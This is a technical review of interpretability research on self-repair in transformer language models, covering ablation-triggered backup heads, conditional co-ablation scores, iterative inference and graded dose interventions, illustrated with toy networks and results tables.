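Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in each of four models to find out how many neurons were involved in the repair. They ranked the neurons of the final MLP layer by how much of the head's lost direct effect each one made up for. That layer has 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They also observed informally that a few top neurons often accounted for nearly all of the layer's net repair.

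Some of the other neurons changed too. Suppose five neurons add 0.5 in total after an ablation while thousands of others subtract 0.3. The layer then restores 0.2, less than the top five neurons add. In the four models, roughly 60% of the neurons hardly changed, and the rest changed by small amounts that tended to cancel out. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired most, out of 4,096, accounted for only about half of the total change, counting both increases and decreases as positive.

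Most of the top neurons in GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models typically lowered the right token's score on the clean run. In Llama-7B, this was true only of the top neuron. Some of the repair in Llama-7B probably came from neurons that increased their support for the right token, so anti-erasure may not account for everything the layer did.

Different neurons responded on different prompts, though the same neurons often responded throughout a single prompt. Rushing and Nanda recorded the ten neurons that did most to offset the loss of L10H11 on each token, and no neuron was among them on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link with suppression neurons, which earlier research had found to lower the probability of groups of related tokens. In that case, the neurons that respond would depend on which tokens the head was promoting, and none would be specific to L10H11. The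 erasure neurons already have a negative effect on the right token on the clean run, so an account of the model's answer has to include them as negative contributions.

### Iterative inference

Neither the normalisation nor anti-erasure explains why a head that had contributed little would start doing what the missing head did. Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible explanation called the iterative inference hypothesis, an older idea about networks whose layers add to a running total. According to this hypothesis, the residual stream contains a provisional prediction, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an ablation leaves a larger error, later layers would have more to correct, and they wouldn't need to have learned to cope with missing parts.

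They describe how this could work for copying a name. An early component writes a signal that a name is needed, and several later heads can supply the name. The first of these heads copies it and probably also writes a signal that this has been done, so the others do little. When a researcher ablates that head, the "needed" signal remains but the "done" signal is missing, so a later head copies the name. This would be ablation-triggered compensation rather than redundancy.

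Some evidence fits this account. Applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before the last layer often gives fairly accurate predictions, so the answer seems to build up gradually. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small also copy names on some ordinary text without ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names. But this is equivalent to zero-ablating everything in between, so it has the usual problems of zero ablation.

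Rushing and Nanda also looked for a "done" signal by adding a head's output to the residual stream that the head reads, then running the head again. In GPT-2 medium, the direct effect of L21H1 fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. Other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis doesn't predict, and some showed a mixture. The fall in L21H1's direct effect could have a simpler cause. The head's input passes through a LayerNorm too, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else the head reads. They report no control for this.

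Patrawala and colleagues found a correction between neighbouring layers that was roughly proportional to the earlier layer's output. This also fits the idea of gradual correction, but reversing part of the previous layer's output doesn't necessarily bring the prediction closer to the right token. It is also unclear how the next layer could isolate that output, since it receives only the sum of everything written so far.

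The hypothesis doesn't seem to apply to every head. Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that models don't repair the loss of induction heads or of heads that attend to the previous token. They suggest that models need these operations on nearly every prompt and therefore have dedicated heads for them. Other operations, such as steering GPT-2 small's name movers away from the repeated name, depend on a chain of earlier heads that a model can't easily repeat in later layers.

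## Finding backups by removing the primary components first

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by chance when they removed the name movers and measured the other heads again. Gong and colleagues turned this procedure into a general method, conditional co-ablation, in a preprint from July 2026. The researcher removes a known set of primary components, then looks for components whose removal now matters more than before. Choosing the primary components in advance avoids a search through every pair and triple of heads.

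### The score

Each candidate component gets a score from two ablations:

score = size of the candidate's effect with the primaries removed − size of its effect with the primaries present

The effect is the set of changes that removing the candidate causes in the logits of the whole vocabulary. Its size is the variance of those changes, weighted by each token's probability on the clean run and averaged over prompts. With v for the change in a token's logit and p for the token's clean probability:

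average change = sum of p × v

size = sum of p × (v − average change)²

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. If removing a head lowers both logits by 1, the probabilities stay the same and the size is 0. Now suppose that removing a head lowers only the first logit, by 1 with the primaries in place and by 2 after they are removed. The sizes are 0.25 and 1, so the head's score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A head that has the same effect in both conditions scores 0, however important it is.

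The procedure needs no gradients. The researcher removes each candidate alone, then the primaries together, then the primaries with each candidate in turn. For GPT-2 small, with three name movers as primaries and the other 141 heads as candidates, this takes 141 + 1 + 141 = 283 altered runs over the prompts. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

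The method doesn't find the primaries. Someone has to supply them, and the ranking depends on that choice.

### What the two propositions establish

The first proposition is that measurements of one component at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove this with an example. Let p be 1 while the primaries are present and 0 once they are gone, and let components b and n both have the value 1:

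output = p + (1 − p) × b

The output never depends on n. While p is 1, it doesn't depend on b either, so removing b or n can't tell them apart. Once p is 0, removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still changes nothing.

Gong and colleagues use "dormant" to describe b's effect rather than its activity. Component b has the value 1 both before and after the primaries are removed, and the output is 1 whenever p or b is 1. This is one of the OR gates that Chen and colleagues describe, and it behaves like network R, so the backup in the proof is genuinely redundant. The proposition also holds for a backup like the one in network C, if the irrelevant component is silent too.

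According to the second proposition, the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the removed components. When only one primary component is removed, this sum is the pairwise interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated by joint ablation.

Two primaries and a backup can also have a three-way interaction. Suppose the output stays at 1 as long as any one of the three remains, and drops to 0 when all three are removed. Removing any two does no harm, so every pairwise interaction is zero. A search through pairs would miss this backup, but removing both primaries first reveals it. On the name task, a version of the score that used only pairwise interactions did almost as well as the full one.

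The second proposition is an exact piece of bookkeeping. It holds for any network and doesn't depend on why the components interact.

### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the score on the name task in GPT-2 small, using the eight documented backups as the right answers. They again measured each ranking by its AUC, which is about 0.5 for a random order.

| Ranking | Needs the name movers removed | AUC |
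|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head alone | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | No | 0.665 |
| Effect after the name movers are gone | Yes | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |
| Activity together with the name movers | No | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | No | 0.96 |

These figures come from the preprint's results tables. Its abstract instead gives 0.815 as the best score from the intact network, without explaining the difference.

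Subtracting the original effect raised the AUC from 0.758 to 0.941, so much of the accuracy in identifying backups comes from comparing the two conditions. But the last two rows show that the intact network also contains a lot of information about the backups. These results don't contradict the first proposition, which covers only measurements of each component by itself. One of the two measurements relates a head's activity to the name movers' activity, and the other requires knowing what a name mover attends to.

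Despite the AUC of 0.941, the eight highest-scoring heads included only four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 included six. Some of the other high-scoring heads may also be backups, since the documented eight accounted for only about half of the compensation by attention heads.

The ranking depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in average depth, damage to the answer and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the documented backups tended to rank below other heads. Removing only one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, but removing four unrelated heads along with the three name movers lowered it to 0.74. Including too many heads in the primary set may therefore harm the ranking more than including too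 few.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads made an incomplete circuit behave more like the full model. They removed the name movers from each and compared the drops in the logit difference. The gap between the two drops, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. (Here, too, the abstract has different figures, a fall from 0.75 to 0.21.)

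Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction, gave an even lower incompleteness of 0.18. But when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze those heads at their clean values, the logit difference fell by only 0.03, so the heads' response to the removal had done little to help the answer. A set of heads can therefore make a circuit more complete without containing the backups that make the repair.

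### The same score for redundancy and compensation

The example networks show what we can and can't conclude from a positive score. They have a single output, so the size of an effect is its square. "Partner" again means b in networks R and C, and s in network S.

| | R | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing the partner alone | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Loss from removing the partner after a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
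| Score | 1 | 1 | −0.36 |
| Partner's clean value | +1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Extra loss from freezing the partner after removing a | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Component b scores 1 in both R and C, even though it was already active in R but inactive in C. The score uses only single and joint ablations, which can't distinguish R from C, so no refinement of it could change this. Incompleteness can't distinguish them either, because a circuit containing only a has an incompleteness of 1 in both networks, and adding b reduces it to 0 in both.

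A high score therefore means that a component matters more after the loss, not necessarily that the component changed what it was doing. Two of the documented backups, L9H0 and L9H7, come too early in the network to respond to the removal. If removing one of them does more damage once the name movers are gone, the cause must be downstream of it.

The suppressor in network S gets a negative score because it has less effect once a is removed. The score therefore tends to miss released suppression, even though McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the heads' self-repair on the name task to the two negative name movers. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the answer does detect this mechanism. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads this way, the top eight repeatedly included L10H7, one of the negative name movers.

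The score also ignores the direction of an effect, because it squares the changes. A head that starts to push towards the wrong name after the removal can score as highly as one that starts to support the right name.

### Adding the freezing test and clean activity

The missing information is in the last two rows of the table, the partner's clean value and the freezing test. Gong and colleagues made both measurements on GPT-2 small, though more thoroughly for some sets of heads than for others.

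With the name movers removed, freezing the eight highest-scoring heads at their clean outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.90 (±0.07). Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread of ±0.37. So the selected heads responded to the removal in a way that supported the answer. Redundancy alone, as in network R, would not have produced this drop.

A larger loss from freezing heads isn't necessarily stronger evidence of a backup. Freezing the eight heads selected by how much their direct contribution changed lowered the logit difference by 1.62. That set often included L10H7, so the loss reflects reduced suppression from that head as well as new support from others.

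Clean measurements suggest that many of the highest-scoring heads were already at work. Gong and colleagues recorded how much the logit difference fell when they removed one head at a time, averaged over each set:

| Set of eight heads | Name movers present | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.046 | 0.102 |
| Highest-scoring heads | 0.112 | 0.136 |

After the removal, the documented backups' average effect on the answer more than doubled. The highest-scoring heads started with a larger average effect, which rose by only 0.024, only slightly more than the spread of about 0.020 between sets of prompts. By this measure, about four-fifths of these heads' effect on the answer after the removal was already present before it. Their effects on other tokens may have grown more, since the score covers the whole vocabulary. An account of how the model processes an ordinary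 sentence should still include these heads, and it would be wrong to call them all dormant.

Using the documented backups as the right answers is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified them by what they did after the knockout, and the score measures something similar. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set in an appendix without removing any components.

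The search started with heads that attend to the right name from the last word and have weights suited to copying names. The three that contributed most to the answer turned out to be the three documented name movers. Excluding heads whose contributions came close to those of the name movers left five weaker contributors. Three were documented backups, and the other two were L11H1 and L11H6. Conditional co-ablation separated these five from the other heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing each head alone. The AUC stayed between 0.970 and 0.992 across 20 variations of the selection criteria.

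Gong and colleagues then checked how the five heads responded to losing the name movers. Freezing the five lowered the logit difference by 0.51, compared with 0.13 for other heads in the same layers with similar effects in the intact model. This is better evidence of compensation than the score alone, because it shows that heads with a weak contribution on the clean run responded to the removal in a way that the answer then depended on. But the five were selected for contributing less than the name movers, not for contributing nothing, so they could already have been doing some of this work before the removal.

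### Other circuits and other models

The eight documented backups are the only ones with established labels, so Gong and colleagues needed another standard for the rest of their tests. They removed a primary set, froze one candidate at a time and counted any further loss as repair by that candidate. They did this in GPT-2 small for four primary sets: the name movers, the heads that steer them away from the repeated name, the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads. They tested each set on three versions of the prompt, for 12 cases in total.

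The rank correlation between the score and the measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but weak, with a mean of +0.123, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was +0.204 for the name movers and +0.030 for the duplicate-token heads. A head's score is therefore a poor predictor of how much repair it contributes. If many high-scoring heads were already active before the removal, the two rankings should differ somewhat, because freezing measures only the response to the removal. Measuring one head at a time may also add noise.

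The second test covered eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. Gong and colleagues removed each model's four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen using their score, then measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four heads and ten random ones. In five, it also did more damage than removing the ten next-strongest induction heads.

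This test doesn't show that the chosen heads were backups, because removing any important heads will do damage, whether or not their role grew after the first removal. Removing heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact network did slightly more damage on average, 6.86 times that of random removal, compared with 6.70 times for conditional co-ablation. Both averages depend heavily on Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratio was above 22 for both methods. Induction heads are also an unpromising place to look for compensation if models don't repair their loss, which was Rushing and Nanda's impression.

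### Components that are active together

Ranking heads by co-activation with the name movers takes less compute than conditional co-ablation. Gong and colleagues measured co-activation as how strongly the length of each head's output varied with that of the name movers across ordinary prompts. The ranking had an AUC of 0.93, but this partly reflected depth, since all the documented backups lie in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, its AUC was 0.776, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation.

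Searching for co-activation should identify b as a's partner in network R, where the two rise and fall together, but not in network C, where b is 0 on every unaltered input. The result in GPT-2 small is therefore further evidence that the documented backups are active on ordinary sentences. It shows when they write to the residual stream, but not whether what they write makes the correct name more likely.

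*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) used co-activation to propose groups of heads and ablation to check them. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight each head gave to any position, and labelled the head "focused" or "unfocused" by comparing that weight with the head's own median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate which heads tended to be focused on the same texts, and a clustering method to group them. Xu zero-ablated one group from each analysis and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size.

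Removing the chosen groups did more damage than removing the random ones in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, on both artificial sequences and natural text. In OLMo 1B, removing a group of ten heads reduced accuracy on natural text from 27.8% to 10.4%. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP subnetworks, clustering at first found no structure on natural text. Xu then sorted the texts by which subnetworks processed them and repeated the clustering. This found 22 heads that grouped together more consistently than chance would explain, but removing them improved the model's predictions.

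Heads can be active together without forming a circuit. Xu points out that they may share an input but contribute little to the output, or they may all add a signal that the rest of the network compensates for. The result in OLMoE looks more like the second possibility.

Removing the whole group tests whether it matters, but not whether its members are redundant or would compensate for each other. The test could also give the wrong answer for network C. Since b is never active on an ordinary input, a group chosen by co-activation would contain only a. Removing a would do no damage, so the test would miss its importance even though a alone performs the task on the clean run. Conditional co-ablation would find b if someone had already identified a as the primary.

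In Pythia 1B, Xu found that removing nine heads lowered the right token's logit by 3.00 on average but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign of downstream redundancy, with later layers partly rebuilding the missing output. A simpler explanation, which requires no redundant route or repair, is that the other likely tokens' logits fell by about as much as the right token's. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the right token's logit. If that logit falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95, so the other likely tokens' logits must have fallen too. A shift that all tokens share doesn't change the probabilities.

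### Searching again after removing a circuit

Another way to look for backups is to find a circuit, remove it and run the same search on what remains. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using a task about living and non-living things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something inanimate, such as a storm. In GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they compared the average logit of several hundred nouns for people with that of several hundred nouns for inanimate things.

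In each model, a gradient-based search ranked the connections between components. Punzo and colleagues kept the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. They then removed that set and searched again. The best circuit they could find in any of the models recovered less than 0.05% of the difference. They also repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections:

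| Model | Difference left after removing the top 20 | Recovered by the best new circuit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The first column already shows that nothing made up for the removed components. The whole remaining network distinguished the two kinds of sentence only slightly, so a search within it was unlikely to find a circuit that did much better. The second search is a useful check, but most of the evidence against a backup is the remaining network's poor performance.

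One of the highest-ranked connections in these models runs from the input to the first MLP layer, where information about the verb enters the computation. Cutting off information that early can disable both a primary component and its backup. In both R and C, setting u to 0 leaves a and b at 0, so a second search would find nothing, even though R contains a redundant pair and C contains a working backup. The evidence from these models therefore suggests that they have no alternative to these early connections, but the later components that use the information could still be redundant or compensate for one another.

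The replacement values could also have kept a backup from responding, because a backup may respond only when information is missing, not when it is wrong. Punzo and colleagues replaced the signal on each removed connection with its value from the paired sentence, so later components in the example would have received information about "flooded" instead of "inspected".

Removing connections also differs from removing components. As in network C, a backup would stay inactive if it still received the primary's output through a connection the search left in place.

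Punzo and colleagues accept that their result doesn't rule out every kind of redundancy. A backup might involve a much larger set of connections, or appear only with different sentences or a different measure of success. They found no strong, compact replacement using the same search.

To test for compensation later in the network, one could leave the early connections intact and remove only the late MLP layers that contribute most to the choice between the two kinds of noun. One could then use conditional co-ablation to find components that matter more without those layers, and freeze them to see whether they had responded to the removal. Ahmad and colleagues observe that such methods mostly find components that compensate after a deletion. One would therefore need to measure each component's contribution on the original sentence before including it in an account of how the model normally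 handles animacy.

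## Graded interventions and the claim that compensation is already present

Conditional co-ablation compares a network with and without its primary components. This comparison can't distinguish a backup that switches on when the primary fails from one that always responds in proportion to the primary's signal. In an October 2026 preprint, Ahmad and colleagues try to distinguish the two by varying the signal in small steps. They conclude that deleting a component recruits nothing new and only releases an opposition that was already present on the clean run.

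### Changing the signal by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues gave instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B a statement and asked whether it was true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Colosseum is in Italy" and "The Colosseum is in France". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit across spellings of the correct verdict minus the average across spellings of the wrong one.

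One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models account for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement lowered the total margin by 52.7% to 56.6%, which Ahmad and colleagues take as the neurons' share of the effect. The swap removes evidence for the right verdict and also adds evidence for the wrong one. If both changes lower the margin equally, neutralising the neurons would lower it by only about half as much.

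The dose, written λ, measures how much of the normal signal is left:

activation at dose λ = midpoint + λ × (clean value − partner's value) / 2

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's values on the two statements. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and −1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 1. When the model reads the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 3, its clean value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to −1, its value on the false statement. Ahmad and colleagues also used doses of −3, −5 and −7, which exaggerate the wrong signal by pushing the neuron outside the range between its two normal values.

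### A straight-line response

They then measured how later parts of the model responded. Most of the components they studied were single neurons, and the rest were single output directions of an attention head or MLP layer. They call all of these "directions" because each one adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. They chose the directions using only the model's weights, keeping those whose vector strongly promotes or suppresses words about truth and falsity, such as "wrong", "genuine" or "lie".

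To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they set the verdict neurons to that dose and recorded the margin. They then replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the verdict neurons had the mirror-image dose, and recorded the margin again. The contribution, E, is a total effect, calculated as the amount by which the margin fell. E is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if the direction opposes it.

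Between doses of +1 and −1, they found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the direction's contribution at the neutral dose, where the verdict neurons favour neither answer. The slope γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the verdict neurons' signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it contributes less. The dose on the clean run is +1, so the contribution there is own + γ.

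Of the 81 directions that come after a verdict neuron, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for other directions, since Ahmad and colleagues selected these for their vocabulary. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model, and the median error was 9% of a direction's range.

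The count of 68 depends only on whether the slope differs from zero, so it includes some directions whose response isn't very linear. One of them is L31.n13669 (neuron 13669 in layer 31), among Mistral's larger counterweights, whose line predicted its responses at the half doses no better than its average response would have.

Other smooth curves fit better than the straight line. Joining the nearest measured doses with straight segments gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, scaled by each point's uncertainty, and a quadratic gave about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows a smooth, nearly linear response but doesn't favor a straight line over the other curves. They also can't test the line beyond a dose of −1, because most responses flatten there.

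The results count against an abrupt switch like the toy self-repair function of McGrath and colleagues. Such a switch would contribute 0 at a dose of +1 and its maximum at every lower dose. A line fitted to doses of +1, 0 and −1 would miss the value at +½ by 58% of the range. However, each measured point is an average over hundreds of pairs, so the average could still look gradual if a direction switched on at a different dose for each pair.

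The slopes also have some basis in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the vector that a verdict neuron writes matches the weights through which a later direction reads the residual stream. Within each model, closer matches tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. The match doesn't give the slope's sign, so distinguishing a counterweight from a relay still requires an intervention.

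### Slopes of the name-task heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small with a different kind of primary, varying the two name movers in layer 9 (L9H6 and L9H9) together. They paired each sentence with a copy that swapped the two names, and used 300 pairs at every dose. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where they can respond.

| Head | Role | Slope | Follows the law |
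|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

Ahmad and colleagues assign these roles. L11H6 isn't one of the eight documented backups, although Gong and colleagues had also identified it as a weak copier of names.

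A head counted as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero and its response didn't curve too much. Seven of the ten heads met both criteria, all with negative slopes. The slope for L10H7, the copy-suppression head, was seven times as steep as the next steepest. L10H6 and L10H1 hardly responded.

L11H10 failed because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. L10H7 was changing at the same time, and L11H10 responds to what L10H7 writes. When Ahmad and colleagues varied L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10's response became nearly linear and its slope steepened almost fourfold, to about −0.27. L10H7 had been absorbing most of the change that L11H10 would otherwise have responded to.

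Comparing the slopes with the weights also suggests that the name movers influence these heads by changing where they attend. The size of the slopes correlated strongly (0.82) with how well the name movers' output matches the weights that determine where a later head attends from the last word, but not with how well it matches the weights that determine what the head copies. This agrees with the earlier finding that the name movers change the attention of both the backups and the negative heads.

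### Where ordinary ablations fall on the scale

An ordinary ablation also sets the primary to some value, so it too has a dose, though the experimenter doesn't choose it. The same ablation can be mild for one pair and extreme for another. In the example with values of 3 and −1, zero ablation sets the neuron to 0 instead of the neutral 1, which is a dose of −½ on the true statement. If the values are instead 3 and 2, the midpoint is 2.5, and zero lies five times as far from it as either normal value does, so the dose on the true statement is −5.

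Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set contains as many true statements as false ones, but it can be far from neutral for a particular pair. Some pairs of statements received doses with magnitudes up to 5.1. On the name task, the typical dose was close to 0 for both name movers, but doses fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of pairs with L9H6 and 8% with L9H9.

The effect of resample ablation depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. If that prompt has the same verdict as the original, the dose is near +1 and the ablation does almost nothing. If it has the opposite verdict, the dose is near −1 and the ablation reverses the signal. Averaging over many replacements therefore mixes runs where the signal barely changed with runs where the primary supported the wrong answer.

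Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the erratic self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text, but they didn't test it there. Ordinary text has no partner prompt to define the scale. The single number also suits a neuron better than a head. Any replacement for a neuron's activation lies on the line through its two normal values, but a head's output is a vector, so a replacement can lie off the line through its two normal outputs. With more than two possible answers, the same replacement can also amount to a different dose for each component that takes it as input.

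With a fixed replacement, the doses for the two statements of a pair always cancel, so the average dose is neutral. In the first example, replacing the neuron's value with zero was a dose of −½ on the true statement, and it is a dose of +½ on the false one. As long as the relationship stays linear, a direction's contribution after an ordinary deletion is therefore its "own" value on average, and deletion changes the contribution from own + γ to own.

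### A negative slope without opposition

In the straight-line law, the contribution always changes by −γ when the primary's signal goes from normal to neutral. For a counterweight this is a rise, whatever the starting point. With a slope of −0.5, for example, the contribution could go from −0.5 to 0, which means the direction has stopped opposing the answer, or from 0 to 0.5, which means it has started to support it.

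Network C is an example of the second case. There, a = u, b = max(0, u − a), and the output is a + b. Let the prompt have u = 1 and its partner u = 0. At dose λ, component a has the value 0.5 + 0.5λ on the prompt, so b is 0.5 − 0.5λ. On the partner, a has the value 0.5 − 0.5λ, which is never below u = 0 at these doses, so b stays at 0. Replacing b by its partner's value therefore lowers the output by

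E(λ) = (0.5 − 0.5λ) − 0 = 0.5 − 0.5λ

So b has an own value of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5. Although b is a perfect counterweight, its clean contribution is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. It therefore does not oppose anything on the clean run, and all of its contribution after the ablation is new.

In network S, the suppressor is s = −0.6a. The same procedure gives E(λ) = −0.6λ, so the suppressor has a real opposing effect of −0.6 on the clean run.

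| | Own | Slope | Clean run (+1) | Neutral (0) | Inverted (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b in network C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| s in network S | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

A negative slope therefore shows opposition on the clean run only if the sum own + γ is also negative. The last column also shows that a suppressor can appear to support the right answer without taking over anything. At a dose of −1 the primary promotes the wrong answer, so a component that opposes the primary helps the right one.

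Ahmad and colleagues could reply that b does oppose the primary's signal in network C, since b would contribute 0.5 if the signal were neutral and the normal signal reduces that to 0. This fairly describes how a and b are connected, but the output on the clean run is 1 + 0, and neither term opposes the answer.

The measure can also give a negative slope to a component that never changes. In network R, component b stays at 1 at every dose on the prompt with u = 1. Replacing b with 0 has no effect on the output while a is intact but lowers it by 1 once a is removed, so b again follows the line 0.5 − 0.5λ. R's line slopes the other way on the partner prompt, so comparing the two prompts would distinguish R from C. Most of the directions in the true/false task had similar slopes on true and false statements, so a simple OR gate like R is unlikely to explain them.

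When Ahmad and colleagues inverted the two verdict neurons in Qwen, the contribution of another neuron, L22.n9609, on true statements rose from 0.29 to 0.39. The inversion could not have changed this neuron's activation, because it lies in the same layer as one verdict neuron and before the other. They left such neurons out of the 81, but the contribution of a direction they included can also rise without a change in its activation. They say it remains open how much of a measured rise comes from a change in the direction's own activation and how much from changes in later components.

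### How many counterweights oppose the verdict

Ahmad and colleagues report own and γ for each of the 68 directions with a reliable slope in the true/false task, so one can calculate their contributions on the clean run and at the neutral dose. The 52 counterweights divide as follows:

| Fitted clean contribution | Fitted contribution at the neutral dose | Number | What the rise consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
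| Negative | Still negative | 33 | Released suppression |
| Negative | Positive | 8 | Released suppression, then new support |
| Positive | More positive | 11 | New support |

The first row includes nearly all the large counterweights and is good evidence for the main claim. It also includes the neuron that Ahmad and colleagues use as their chief example in each model. Gemma's L38.n7088 has an own value of −0.195 and a slope of −0.653. It opposes the right verdict by about 0.85 on the clean run and still opposes it by about 0.2 when the signal is neutral. It supports the right verdict only after the verdict neurons have begun to signal the wrong one. Ordinary deletion of the verdict neurons should make such a neuron oppose the right verdict less, so there is no need to suppose that it takes over their function.

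The components in the other two rows are exceptions, though most are very weak. The eight in the second row are all in Llama, and none has an own value above 0.003. Three counterweights in Mistral are larger. Two, a neuron and a direction in an attention head, support the right verdict by about 0.2 on the clean run and by more once the signal is neutral. The third, L24.n4907, closely matches component b in network C. Its own value is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so its fitted clean contribution, averaged over true and false statements, is 0.002.

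Ahmad and colleagues label directions as hybrids when their clean role and slope disagree. They still state as a general finding that the directions responsible for self-repair already oppose the verdict neurons in the clean model. Their results support this for most counterweights but not all.

They also say their work does not rule out what they call genuine gating, in which a component has almost no connection to the primary on the clean run and becomes active only after an ablation. But they would count network C as a counterweight because its slope is −0.5, even though its backup is completely silent on the clean run. Genuine gating, as they define it, is therefore narrower than ablation-triggered compensation.

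### The backup name movers on the clean run

For GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues list each head's slope but not its own value or clean contribution. They infer from the negative slopes that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a connection already active in the clean model. The slopes alone can't show that the backup heads were opposing the correct name. L11H2, for example, has a slope of −0.127, so it opposes the name on the clean run only if its own value is below 0.127.

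L10H0 is one of the three name movers and copies the right name on an ordinary sentence. Its slope is −0.055, so it contributes somewhat more when the other two name movers' signal weakens. This negative slope doesn't mean that L10H0 normally works against the answer.

Gong and colleagues found that the backups' contribution to the logit difference on the clean run was also positive, at +0.57 for all eight. This is a direct effect, whereas Ahmad and colleagues measure total effects, and the two could have different signs. A backup in layer 10 that writes "Mary" also gives L11H10 more of a prediction to suppress, so its total effect can be smaller than its direct one. But Gong and colleagues measured total effects too, by removing the backups one at a time from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.046 on average, which also indicates that the backups slightly support the right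 name on the clean run.

L11H2 may be an exception to the average. Wang and colleagues found that it favoured the wrong name in the intact model, and it has the steepest slope of any backup head. The claim that opposition already exists may well be right for this head.

The slopes are also small compared with the change after a deletion. The slopes of the six documented backups that can respond add up to about −0.26, so their total contribution should rise by about 0.26 when the signal goes from normal to neutral. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11. The two figures are on different scales, and Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and also removed L10H0, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much.

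The gap may arise because the neutral dose removes only the difference between the name movers' outputs for the two versions of the sentence and keeps whatever those outputs have in common. If part of that common output indicates that a name has been copied, the backups would still receive it at every dose from +1 to −1. Zero ablation would remove it, and the backups might respond to its absence. This would fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that most backups hardly depend on the part of the output that raises the logit of "Mary".

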